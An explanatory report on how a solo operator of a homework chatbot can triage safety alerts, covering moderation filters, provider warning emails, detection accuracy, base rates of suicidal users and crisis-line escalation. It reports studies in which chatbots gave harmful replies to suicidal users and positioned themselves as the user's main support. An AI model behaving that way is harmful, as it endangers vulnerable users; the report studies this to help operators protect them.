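# Who to alert when a small, untrained chatbot operator receives a safety warning

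## Small operators and the alerts they receive

A small operator is a person or small business without specialist safety staff that offers the public a chatbot built on another company's model. Such an operator occasionally receives an alert, which is any message suggesting that something in a conversation has gone badly wrong. It can be an error code, a flag in a log, an automated email or a complaint. A user may be thinking of suicide, threatening a classmate, or looking for information that the model's supplier forbids. Someone then has to triage the alerts, which means sorting them by urgency and deciding which need action, and pass on the serious ones. An escalation path is the agreed sequence of people and bodies who receive those alerts, with the conditions for each step. Large platforms employ people to do this work, but a small operator may not think about it until an alert arrives.

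Every conversation of this sort has three parties. The model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains and runs the model. The small operator builds an app or website around the model, writes the instructions that give the chatbot its character, and pays the provider for usage. The user types into the operator's app and may not know whose model produces the replies. Each time the user sends a message, the operator's software forwards it to the provider through an application programming interface (API) and gets a reply back.

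The arrangement splits the information needed in an emergency between the provider and the operator. The provider's systems process the text but normally don't have the writer's name or address. The operator may have an email address and perhaps payment details, but an operator with thousands of users reads almost none of the text.

A small operator might be one person who built a study companion, a chatbot that helps students with homework and revision, and runs it alone on a provider's API. It has 20,000 users a week, some of them probably under 18. Nearly all want help with schoolwork such as quadratic equations or essay plans, but a few write late at night about things other than schoolwork.

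### Five kinds of alert

What the owner of the study companion ought to do depends first on what kind of alert has come in. There are five.

- A user may be in danger. A student writes that she wants to die, or that someone at home hits her.
- A user may harm others. A student describes what he would like to do to a teacher, with a name and a day.
- Someone may have uploaded or asked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which the law treats separately from almost everything else a chatbot might handle.
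- Someone may be misusing the model, for instance to get help with a computer intrusion or a dangerous pathogen. The culprit need not be a student at all, since a stranger with a stolen API key can run up requests in the operator's name.
- The chatbot itself may behave harmfully, by encouraging a student to stop eating, say. Here the thing to fix is the operator's own product.

One conversation can fall into several of these categories. For example, a fifteen-year-old who writes that an adult is demanding nude photographs is in danger, and the same chat may contain illegal images.

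The kinds of alert also differ in how they reach the operator. Model providers send warnings about CSAM and misuse because both break their rules. A student in despair has broken no rule. The operator will usually learn about her, or about a chatbot giving bad advice, only if it has set up a way to detect such cases.

### The operator's own filter

Operators usually set up a moderation filter, a separate model that sorts text or images into categories of harm. OpenAI offers one for free, and its guide, *Moderation*, lists thirteen categories, including self-harm, threatening harassment, violence, and sexual content involving minors. The operator's software sends the student's message to the filter and gets back an overall flag (true or false), a flag for each category, and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each category. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores about 0.86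 for violence and 0.001 for self-harm. The operator can also request scores together with the chatbot's reply, and they then cover both the student's message and the reply. Operators can catch bad replies through these scores or through user complaints. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends giving users an easy way to report problems and having a human monitor the inbox.

None of this alerts anyone yet. The model keeps replying as normal, and OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. So the owner of the study companion has to write the rule that shows the student a crisis line and emails the owner when the filter flags a statement of intent to self-harm. Without that rule, the owner ends up with a log of distressed messages that nobody reads.

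The categories fit the five kinds of alert only loosely. One covers speakers who say that they are harming themselves or intend to, which is close to what an operator needs. No equivalent category covers speakers who intend violence, so the nearest match for a student who means to hurt someone is threatening harassment. The violence category covers content that depicts death, violence or injury, so an essay on the Somme could trigger it. The category for sexual content involving minors covers any such content that includes a person under 18. It could flag a child disclosing abuse, an adult looking for abusive material and a sixth-former writing about *Lolita*, and the owner would want to respond very differently to each. This category also checks only text, so an image sent without text scores zero whatever it depicts. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* warns developers that the filter is no substitute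 for dedicated detection.

Many chatbots stream their replies, showing the words as the model produces them, but the scores for a streamed reply arrive only once the whole text is available, by which time the student has read it. Sometimes the check fails and the software receives an error instead of scores. A good refusal can also raise a flag because it mentions the harmful subject. And because OpenAI keeps upgrading the underlying model, a threshold that worked in spring may need adjusting by autumn.

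Other alerts are false positives, raised by conversations in which there was no real danger. In April 2026 a developer posted an example on OpenAI's forum under the title *False positive*. The filter had flagged a message for self-harm and violence when it was an ordinary question for a study companion about solving simultaneous equations, "Is elimination the easiest method here?" Khan Academy's much larger study chatbot, Khanmigo, uses OpenAI's technology to review conversations. It flags threats, even when a student means them as a joke, and references to self-harm, and Khan Academy concedes that the system makes errors. How much such errors reduce the value of an alert depends on how rare real danger is among the users.

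### The warning from the provider

The provider also checks whatever the operator sends. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which covers GPT-5 and later models, describes three steps. Classifiers, which are models that sort text by type, assign each request a risk level. If requests from one organization (a customer account, even if it belongs to one person) repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days, OpenAI stops that organization's access to the model. The error goes to the operator's software, where it may look like any other failed request, and the email is the first notice addressed to a person.

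With 20,000 students behind a single account, the last step would cut off all of them for the conduct of a few. OpenAI addresses this with the safety identifier, a label that the operator's software attaches to each request so that the provider can tell users apart. The operator creates the label by hashing something stable, such as the student's email address. Hashing turns the address into a string of characters that is always the same for that student and does not itself reveal the address. For a visitor who has not logged in, the operator can use a session ID instead. OpenAI recommends identifiers for any product with individual users but does not require them. They replaced an older field called "user", which appears in developers' earlier accounts of these warnings.

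If students have individual identifiers, OpenAI can act against a single student. It may first hold back a streamed reply while it runs further checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier, and every later GPT-5 request with that identifier fails. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, which is harsh for a student the classifiers have misjudged. It also expects the operator to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

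These measures have a narrow purpose. OpenAI says it may currently restrict or block an identifier for risky or suspicious work in biology or chemistry, though it may change the criteria. A student revising toxicology is therefore more likely to trigger a provider's warning than a student who wants to die. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar process for models that the company rates High or Critical for hacking ability, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, which a study companion has little reason to use. Under that process, an operator who sends no identifiers may temporarily lose access for the whole organization. If the operator does send them, the loss may be limited to the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Anyone who needs access back before the seven-day period ends can ask support.

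CSAM alerts follow a separate process. OpenAI reports any user who tries to generate or upload CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that if the user belongs to a developer's app, the company also notifies the developer and gives them the chance to ban the user first. OpenAI bans developers who let a persistent pattern continue. Anthropic's *CSAM Detection and Reporting* says that the company notifies the user or organization whenever it makes a report to NCMEC. These notices are the clearest case of a provider telling a small operator about a possible crime by a particular user, and the operator is expected to act on them.

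### What the warning leaves out

Developers sometimes post OpenAI's warning emails on its public forum. In *Need Help* (2024), the owner of a free, ad-funded website of AI writing tools describes an email from OpenAI saying that the site was producing a high volume of requests related to the exploitation, harm or sexualisation of children. The owner had no moderation filter, suspected a competitor of sabotage, and asked other forum users what to do. They said to install the filter immediately. The owner did, then complained that it was flagging words like "romantic", "love" and "adult".

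A thread from March 2025, *False Child exploitation policy violation warning from OpenAI?!*, contains the full text of such an email. The email identifies the organization and the category of violation, points to the free filter, allows fourteen days to fix the problem and invites an appeal by reply. It includes no example of an offending request, no dates and nothing to identify the user responsible. It also gives no guidance on what to do if a real child is at risk.

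In this case OpenAI sent the warning to some developers by mistake. One recipient had an unreleased app that summarised wine menus, and its API key had been inactive for 24 days. Another used the API only to extract data from transfer receipts. That developer appealed and asked for an example of the violation. OpenAI replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the warning and would consider no further appeals. A company representative later wrote in the thread that the warning had gone to too many organizations, and apologies followed. A developer who believed the warning and the appeal decision would have searched for an abuser who did not exist.

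Even a warning that identifies a user may not help. *Banned with no communication/transparency even after implementing moderation endpoint* describes a role-playing game developer who received a user ID with the warning but could not find it in the game's database. A stolen key or an error at OpenAI might explain the mismatch. The developer began filtering, but only for the category named in the warning, and lost access about a month later after three unanswered emails.

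The case closest to the study companion comes from Microsoft's Azure, a cloud service that sells access to OpenAI's models. Alvarez (2025), in *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, wrote on behalf of a platform where medical students upload study material. Azure had blocked the platform's entire service for behaviour that "may violate our content policy". Alvarez guessed that explicit medical vocabulary was the cause but could not check, and the support portal sent him back to the public forum. The only answer he got there was AI-generated, appeared nine seconds after his question, and suggested contacting support, among other things.

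These examples come from people with a grievance. People rarely start a thread to report a clear and accurate warning, so the forum can't be used to estimate how often warnings are wrong or uninformative. OpenAI's practice may also have improved. According to its current help article on account warnings, recipients should check the notice for the reason and next steps, and use the link in the email to appeal, so OpenAI at least intends the notice to include more than a category. OpenAI also publishes fuller advice, though operators have to find it themselves. In its CSAM guidance, it tells developers to refer a child in imminent danger to emergency services and lists free programmes for small platforms.

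### Anthropic, Google and bots on a host platform

Anthropic publishes less detail about its process. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeal* ties warnings for API customers to violations that continue to meet thresholds across the whole account, and customers can object by email. A warning may therefore result from many students' requests rather than a single conversation. An operator needs records to trace the cause, and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* begins with storing an ID for every API call. Operators can also send Anthropic hashed user IDs, which let it locate violations more precisely. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a go-between service that does this for several providers, taking one label per user and forwarding it to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta in the form each expects.

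Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* acknowledges that the company's detection can produce both false positives and false negatives. Its *Child safety guidance for developers*, written partly for people who have just received a notification, applies the same child-safety obligations to every developer, regardless of the platform's size. For products that serve minors, as the study companion probably does, Anthropic suggests additional measures that include monitoring and reporting mechanisms, and someone has to read what those mechanisms produce.

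Google keeps prompts and replies from its Gemini API for 55 days to monitor abuse. Automated systems scan the traffic, and authorised employees may look at a project that consistently appears suspicious. Google's *Additional usage policies* lists four possible steps: an email to understand the operator's use case, a temporary limit on usage, a temporary suspension and, for serious violations, closure of the account. All four concern the operator's access, and the scheme does not include helping a user in danger.

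Customers of these two companies also complain of vagueness. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that the 60 employees of a firm called Belo lost access to Anthropic's Claude after an email that did not specify which rule anyone had broken. A developer on Google's forum made a similar complaint about a suspension over "hijacked resources".

*Paid Tier 3 Gemini API User Suspended for "Hijacked Resources"* offers only guesses about what triggered the suspension, from shared routing to too many simultaneous requests.

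People who build a bot inside another company's product may be unable to read its conversations. OpenAI's custom GPTs, for example, are versions of ChatGPT that a creator configures with instructions and files, and that people use within ChatGPT itself. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* says that creators cannot view individual conversations. An older reply on the company's forum, in *Privacy Concerns Regarding Access to Prompts/Chat Logs in Custom GPT Models*, mentions little beyond a count of conversations started. GPTs that connect to an outside service are a partial exception, because ChatGPT may send relevant parts of a user's message to that service, and the creator may be the one running it. Otherwise, monitoring falls to OpenAI, which may review flagged content, warn users and restrict a GPT's visibility, according to its *Transparency and content moderation*. If the owner of the study companion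 had built it as a custom GPT, a student's message about suicide would never have reached them. OpenAI no longer allows new GPTs on personal accounts and plans to retire the format, with a standard date of 11 December 2026 for affected Enterprise workspaces.

### Who reads the alert

The providers have staff to handle this on their own products. OpenAI allows only trained experts on the responsible teams to see flagged child-safety material, and it employs investigators who look for banned users trying to return. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a Safeguards team of specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering.

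Their advice to developers assumes something similar on a smaller scale. The most comprehensive safeguard in Anthropic's advice is an internal human review system. OpenAI's CSAM guidance calls for a written playbook that sets out who reviews reports, how to escalate urgent cases, and who has the authority to decide. It also asks developers to train reviewers, support teams and on-call staff. At the study companion, the owner does all three jobs and fixes the bugs, so no one is available while the owner sleeps.

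## What an untrained person can judge from an alert

When the owner of the study companion opens the night's alerts in the morning, most of them will probably be false because so few students are in danger. This can happen even with a good filter.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 30 of the study companion's 20,000 weekly users would have such conversations. If a filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 19,970 users, the owner gets 27 true alerts, about 200 false ones, and no alert for the remaining three students. The share of alerts that are real, called the positive predictive value, is then 27 out of 227, or 12%. If the filter wrongly flags only 0.1% of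 the others, the false alerts fall to about 20 and the share rises to 57%. Catching more of the 30 makes much less difference, since even a filter that caught them all but still wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise the share only from 12% to 13%.

The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, where people bring all sorts of troubles. They bring mostly homework to the study companion, so its rate may be lower, although its users are also younger, which could raise it. If the companion's true rate were a tenth of OpenAI's, the less accurate filter would produce about three true alerts and 200 false ones. OpenAI also warns that its estimate may change materially as its methods mature.

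Such signs also don't mean that a student is about to attempt suicide. The 27 alerts are true only in that the student wrote something the filter is meant to detect. The owner can't tell from OpenAI's estimate how many of the 30 are in danger tonight.

The calculation also counts people, but a filter checks messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. If each of the 20,000 students sends 20 messages a week, that is about 200 of 400,000 messages. The better filter, with its 0.1% error rate, catches 180 of these and wrongly flags about 400 others, so only 31% of its alerts are correct. Students who send more messages are more likely to trigger a false alert. Grouping the alerts by student before reading them would at least shorten the list.

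### Detecting a crisis in the text

The 90% and 1% above are invented. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, measured the real figures for OpenAI's free moderation filter, which a small operator is most likely to install. They used language models to generate 1,800 messages, half describing a crisis and half about routine health matters such as appointments and insurance. The filter wrongly flagged one of the 900 routine messages. It flagged 91.6% of the messages about violence towards others, 67.5% of those about suicide, 49.3% of those about abuse and 9.7% of those about neglect. OpenAI didn't design the filter to find neglect, so an owner who relies on it will miss most such messages.

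On 794 messages written by people, all related to mental health, the same filter caught 88.2% of the crises and wrongly flagged 10.1% of the other messages. Telling a crisis from a sad but safe message is harder than telling it from a question about insurance. Because the study companion's traffic is mostly algebra, its false alarm rate is probably closer to the earlier, lower figure, except on essays about war.

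Nelson and colleagues were mainly testing a filter built by their employer, Verily, which also paid for the study. Verily's filter did much better than OpenAI's on the simulated messages. Both did worse on the human-written messages, where Verily's wrongly flagged 14% of the safe ones.

Evidence from real conversations is rarer. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose developer employs several of them. An AI model read each conversation four times and flagged it if at least three readings found signs of suicide or self-harm. Clinicians who could not see those results then reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations and found such signs in six. The model had flagged all six and five others. With only six cases, the model's true detection rate could be as low as 54%.

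The table applies these measurements to the study companion, with 30 students showing signs of suicidal intent and 19,970 others. It treats each student as one message or conversation.

| Filter | Caught | Others wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 1% | 27 | 200 | 12% |
| Invented example, fewer errors | 90% | 0.1% | 27 | 20 | 57% |
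| OpenAI's filter, simulated messages | 67.5% | 0.1% | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| OpenAI's filter, human-written messages | 88.2% | 10.1% | 26 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Ash's AI reviewer, real conversations | 100% | 0.8% | 30 | 170 | 15% |

Among Ash's users, about 1% of conversations contained signs of suicide or self-harm, and 55% of the flags were real. In a homework app, where such signs are rarer, the same accuracy would mean that only 15% of the flags were real. An operator who reads a vendor's accuracy claims should therefore ask what kind of users the vendor tested the system on.

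All these figures overstate the filters' performance in one respect, because many people are less direct than the messages tested. Nine in ten of Nelson and colleagues' crisis messages stated the danger directly, and OpenAI's filter still missed a third of those about suicide. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SuiChat-CN*, collected 13,312 stretches of conversation from Chinese Telegram groups about suicide, and 37.6% of the high-risk ones contained only implicit signals such as euphemisms and wordplay. In one example, the psychologists gave a low risk rating to a person who used the words "die" and "suicide", because a friend's next message made clear that the person had just lost a game. In another, they gave a high risk rating to someone who talked of wanting to "leave", which sounds harmless without the surrounding conversation about life having no meaning.

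Wang and colleagues also tested models that saw only the suspicious message, without the rest of the conversation. On a 100-point accuracy score, GPT-5 dropped from 72.0 to 69.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 76.4 to 73.4. These drops are smaller than their examples would suggest, and a few weaker models improved. Both models scored well below 100 even with the full conversation, but they were sorting messages into six levels of risk, which is harder than raising a flag.

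Practitioners who advised on *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a Singaporean test of indirect language, said English-speaking teenagers use "sewer slide" for suicide and "barcode" for self-harm scars. One user of the chatbot Ash had invented a private system of shapes and colours for different levels of danger. Ash's safety classifier missed the coded messages, but the chatbot, which had the rest of the conversation, interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

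*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbot models on about 2,000 messages and found that all five handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly. The models included GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano, which are now well behind the best, so the size of the problem has probably changed. OpenAI has described a related weakness in ChatGPT. When its system failed to block content it should have blocked, the classifier had usually underestimated the severity.

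### Predicting what someone will do

Suppose the owner opens an alert and finds that a student really has written that she wants to die. Her message doesn't show whether she will act on it, and people who assess suicide risk for a living are bad at predicting this.

*Doctors, suicide and mental illness* cites a review of risk assessments, which found that the overwhelming majority of people rated high risk do not kill themselves and that about half of all suicides occur among people rated low risk. It also describes a health service for doctors that assessed every patient and discussed the ratings at weekly team meetings. Of 21 doctors who died, the service had rated 16 as low risk and three as high. Nelson and colleagues cite two further studies for the claim that clinicians detect suicidal crises only slightly better than chance.

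The same arithmetic limits both algorithms and the filters. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* combined 53 studies that tried to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. In the groups studied, 6% to 17% of the people flagged later harmed themselves. In populations where the outcome is rare, the review puts the figure at 0.1%. To see why, suppose one person in 10,000 will die by suicide, and a test is ten times as likely to flag that person as anyone else. A flagged person's odds of dying by suicide are then about one in 1,000.

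*Health Professionals Facing Suicidal Patients* describes suicide risk assessment as one of the hardest clinical skills to learn. It requires asking the patient directly whether they want to die, have a plan and have the means to carry it out. A clinician can ask these questions in person, but a chatbot owner reading the log the next day can't.

The chatbot could have asked the student for more information, but chatbots don't always do this. Tan and colleagues gave 2,001 prompts to five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and had other AI models score the replies against standards modelled on the judgements of six practitioners. The models offered support in 90.5% to 99.9% of the cases where the standard called for it, but asked a needed follow-up question in only 60.0% to 82.5%. If the chatbot comforts the student without asking whether she has a plan, the operator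 will learn little from the log.

A user who denies having suicidal thoughts may still be at risk. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) cites a 2003 study in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their last conversations. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer written for a workshop of AI companies and clinicians, says the best predictor is past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-harm. Most chatbots have no access to that history. The primer also reports that some specialists question whether anyone should assign risk levels at all, because people can move towards a crisis and back again within a single conversation. By the time the owner reads an alert from 2 a.m., the student may be in much more danger or much less.

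The owner therefore has no sound basis for labelling a student "low risk" and closing the alert. They can respond to her message without predicting what she will do.

Threats against other people pose a similar problem, and there is less data on them. OpenAI's estimates don't include a rate for violent intent, so the owner can't do the calculation for those alerts. Only 21 of the messages in Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' test involved violent thoughts. Their definition also covers violent thoughts that frighten the person having them, which may come from anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. A student who writes "What if I snap and hurt someone?" may be asking for help.

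In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, law professor Diab writes that professionals assess a threat by considering the person's intent, capability and inclination. They look beyond the person's words to their psychiatric and criminal history and possible access to weapons, information that a chat log rarely contains. Diab gives the example of the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, where eight people died. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account months earlier, but it knew only what was in the chats. The police knew about repeated mental-health crises and had seized guns from the household, though the lawful owner later petitioned to get them back.

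Diab takes this as a reason not to force AI companies to report threats. The case also supports a different reading, because the police had only the history and the company had only the conversations. Someone who already knows the student might see the significance of a fragment that the study companion's owner can't interpret.

### The person reading the alerts

A person who reviews a machine's flags can go wrong in two opposite ways. One is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated judgement over contrary evidence, which researchers have studied mostly in fields such as aviation and medicine. An owner with this bias would treat all 227 alerts in the first example as emergencies and alarm 200 students who were fine. The other is alert fatigue, in which a person stops paying attention after too many false alarms. With only 12% of alerts real, there is about a 28% chance that the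 first ten the owner opens are all false, and the owner may then only glance at the next one.

Trained reviewers struggle with the volume too. In the first round of the Ash audit, Stamatis and colleagues sent a conversation to clinicians if at least one of the AI model's four readings flagged it and the app's own safety classifier had not. The clinicians received 276 of 10,000 conversations and found no sign of suicide or self-harm in 231 of them. A company with clinical psychologists could not sustain that workload, so for the second round the researchers required three flags out of four. The number sent for review fell to 68, of which about half were correctly flagged. The owner of the study companion could face about 200 false alarms every week.

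Raising the threshold seems to have done little harm at Ash. In the first round, clinicians found three conversations about self-harm in which the app had not provided crisis resources, and all three had received at least three flags. The higher threshold was safer for Ash partly because its chatbot nearly always offered crisis resources, whether or not a human read the conversation. An operator whose chatbot doesn't do this would take a bigger risk by making the same change.

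Neither Stamatis and colleagues nor Nelson and colleagues tested an untrained person working alone, so we can only guess how far such a person would defer to a flag or how soon their attention would fade.

Experts often disagree with one another, which gives an owner less reason to distrust their own reading. Four people with backgrounds in psychology, mental health and lived experience labelled 206 messages for Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues. Their agreement was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When one of them saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed in 71% to 77% of cases.

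Tan and colleagues had three clinicians and three peer supporters annotate the same 30 cases. Within each group, the labels that any two people chose overlapped by only about half, and the clinicians were barely more consistent than the peer supporters (0.55 against 0.51). The sample is tiny, and peer supporters have more experience than the owner of a homework app. The study also measured whether annotators agreed, not whether they were right. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a clinician could tell what an ambiguous message means just by reading it.

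Clear messages are easier to judge. The two clinicians who labelled Nelson and colleagues' simulated messages agreed almost perfectly, at 0.99. Most of those messages either stated a danger outright or asked about something like a bill, and an untrained reader could probably sort them nearly as well as the clinicians did.

Written instructions help with the remaining judgements. Three psychology students who labelled conversations for Wang and colleagues started with an agreement score of 0.57. After three rounds of work on the guidelines they reached 0.73, and in the main task they scored between 0.84 and 0.88. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians used a 30-item form to rate 90 simulated conversations, and their agreement was 0.77. An AI model using the same form had an agreement of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus.

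Bentley and colleagues' form mostly asks about the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it asked directly about suicide, offered crisis resources or encouraged the user to rely on it instead of people. An owner can and should check these points in their own logs, because a real alert about a student often also indicates a problem with the product. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in 960 simulated conversations with people who were thinking about or planning suicide. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were the safest, but each still produced at least one harmful reply in nearly half its conversations, though most of these were isolated lapses. The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, averaged 15 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation.

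### Asking instead of predicting

The ability to predict suicide may be the wrong test for a lay person. Teachers, clergy and friends help suicidal people without it. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) builds on this tradition of "community helpers", also called gatekeepers. They have no clinical training but learn to notice warning signs, ask about them directly, listen, and connect the person with suitable help. One common method is QPR ("question, persuade, refer"). Saltz and Leibowicz note that its gatekeepers can come from the general public.

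Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to play this role. They object to systems that refuse to talk and paste in a hotline number, a response they think protects the developer more than the user. A teenager opening up for the first time may take the stock reply as a rejection and not try again. In their proposal, the chatbot would ask about the danger, stay in the conversation, and work out a next step the person is willing to take, perhaps by practising a call to a crisis line. It would also acknowledge its limits and say that trained people are more reliable.

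The argument is persuasive as far as it goes, because it replaces a question nobody can answer well (will she do it?) with tasks an ordinary person can learn. But it is an argument by analogy. Kaveladze and colleagues cite a 2009 review of gatekeeper training without giving its results, and report no trial of their own. Some of them work for LivingWorks, which sells such training, and several have worked for Microsoft, which sells chatbots. To settle the matter for lay adults, a trial would have to follow the people they try to help, because a course can leave its trainees better informed and more confident without making anyone safer.

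The analogy also fits the chatbot better than its owner. A community helper is usually someone the person already knows, and is there when the person speaks. The owner of the study companion is a stranger who reads a private message hours later. An email from them asking about suicide might comfort some students but horrify others. So for most alerts, the chatbot has to do the asking and listening during the conversation, and the owner has to set it up and test it beforehand. Kaveladze and colleagues limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents and call for stricter safeguards for younger children, some of whom probably use the study companion.

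### Questions the owner can answer

An untrained owner can learn a good deal from the facts in an alert. The owner can first check whether the student is writing about themselves or about a text such as Hamlet. The owner can then check whether the message names a target, a place or a time, whether it mentions a plan or a means the student already has, and whether something has already happened, such as an injury. The conversation may also show that the writer, or someone they describe, is a child. Finally, the owner can see whether other messages from the same student raise the same concern, and whether the chatbot replied as it should have.

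A reader can answer these questions without a theory of suicide or violence, and two careful readers would usually give the same answers. The questions also match a distinction clinicians make. Liao and colleagues separate thinking about suicide from planning it with a means or a time, because planning calls for a different response.

A yes is much more useful than a no. If a student names a teacher and a day of the week, the alert is urgent, whatever the owner thinks of the student's tone. The absence of such details proves very little, because many people in danger speak indirectly or deny the danger. An owner who dismissed every alert that didn't include a plan would be making the same prediction that clinicians get wrong.

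If the warning is about misuse, the owner can check which safety identifier was attached to the requests, whether they resemble anything the app normally produces, and whether someone may have stolen the API key. The owner needs a specialist to judge whether a technical question about a pathogen is dangerous.

The owner can't find out some things from the log, however long they study it. If a boy writes that he will hurt Mr Harris on Friday, the owner can see the name and the day within seconds, but not whether the boy is joking, whether he has done anything like it before, or whether there is a gun in his house. The boy's parents, his school or the police might know.

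## Who can be notified, and what each can do

The owner of the study companion could pass an alert to someone who knows the student, is trained in suicide prevention, or can go to her door. How much these people can do depends on what the owner can tell them. With only an email address and a troubling passage of text, the owner can write to the student but often can't tell an ambulance crew where to go.

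Every notification also carries a risk for the student. It may reveal a secret to the wrong relative or bring armed police to her home. Because most alerts are false, these risks fall largely on students who were never in danger.

### The user

The chatbot can respond to the student within seconds, even without her name or address. The owner can also write to her later.

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the US national crisis line, takes calls, texts and online chats. Its *Safety Processes on Social Media* advises people who manage online communities. If a member seems at risk of suicide but not about to act, the moderator should contact them directly, following a process set up in advance, and connect them with a crisis line or local mental-health services. The moderator should not act as a clinician. If the member may be about to act, the moderator should call 911, the US emergency number.

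Most of this applies to a chatbot too, but a student using one, unlike someone who posts in a community, may assume that nobody else reads what she writes. A kind message within the chat will therefore surprise her less than an email from the owner the next day. A parent or sibling might also see the email. To guard against this when it phones someone, Samaritans, the British and Irish crisis line, leaves no message if another person picks up. An operator who writes to a student can at least keep the subject line neutral.

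The student may not call a crisis line even if she is pointed to one. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only a minority of people called a crisis line after an online search about suicide had shown them one. People with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes but, on average, not their behaviour. This research doesn't cover chatbot users, so the share who act on a chatbot's referral could be higher or lower.

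Nepal and colleagues tested how chatbots respond when a suicidal user declines help. In 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots, a scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined help up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply, but they differed widely in whether they kept recommending it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the recommendation at the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually repeated it through all ten.

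The Claude models rarely mentioned outside help again but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but, once the user changed the subject, hardly ever asked whether they were safe. Neither extreme is obviously right. The chatbots that stopped recommending help soonest also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. Gatekeeper training would suggest finding out why the person doesn't want to call, but only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help asked about the obstacles.

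The researchers ran the models without operator instructions, so the owner of the study companion may be able to improve on these results by adding some. The instructions could tell the chatbot to ask what makes calling hard, suggest a text line or a relative instead, and return to the subject later. The owner should test this by playing a student who refuses, and repeat the test whenever the model changes, because in all five pairs of versions that Nepal and colleagues compared, the newer one gave up sooner.

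### Crisis lines

An owner who doesn't know what to do can call a crisis line for advice. 988 accepts calls about other people, and *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2022) cites early figures that put these at about a quarter of all calls. The owner shouldn't have to wait long. The system sends a call to a national backup centre if the local one hasn't answered within two minutes, or five minutes for texts and chats, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress.

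The *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022) recommends that counsellors ask a third party who reports that someone is at risk for everything they know about the danger, contact details for the person at risk, and the third party's own details and relationship to that person. The counsellor may then set up a three-way call, contact the person directly, or arrange a visit by a mobile crisis team. Counsellors send emergency services without the person's agreement only as a last resort.

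An owner who calls 988 should say early in the call where the student lives, if they know. 988 routes calls by the caller's approximate location, so an owner in Ohio who is worried about a student in Oregon will normally reach a counsellor who knows the services in Ohio.

Much of what a counsellor can suggest assumes that the caller knows the person, but the owner can't sit with the student or drive her to hospital. The Helpline Center's *Reporting Suicidal Comments Made on Social Media* (2026) says a 988 counsellor's plan may involve contacting the platform where someone made a worrying comment. Here the platform is the study companion, so the owner would be the person to contact.

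Gould and colleagues studied 172 third-party calls from 2016 to 2018, all about people whom the counsellor considered at imminent risk of suicide. Family and friends made 87% of the calls. In every call but one, the counsellor or the caller agreed to do something. In 41% of calls, they found a response that didn't involve emergency services, such as a mobile crisis team or a relative who would keep watch. Counsellors themselves contacted the person at risk in only 2% of calls, perhaps because the caller was usually in a better position to do it.

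Emergency services became involved in 58% of the calls. This happened in 68% of calls when the caller hadn't learned of the danger face to face, and 44% when they had. It happened in 67% of calls when the counsellor couldn't tell whether an attempt was in progress, and 37% when the counsellor could rule one out. An owner who has only a chat log would usually have had no face-to-face contact and be unable to tell whether an attempt was in progress.

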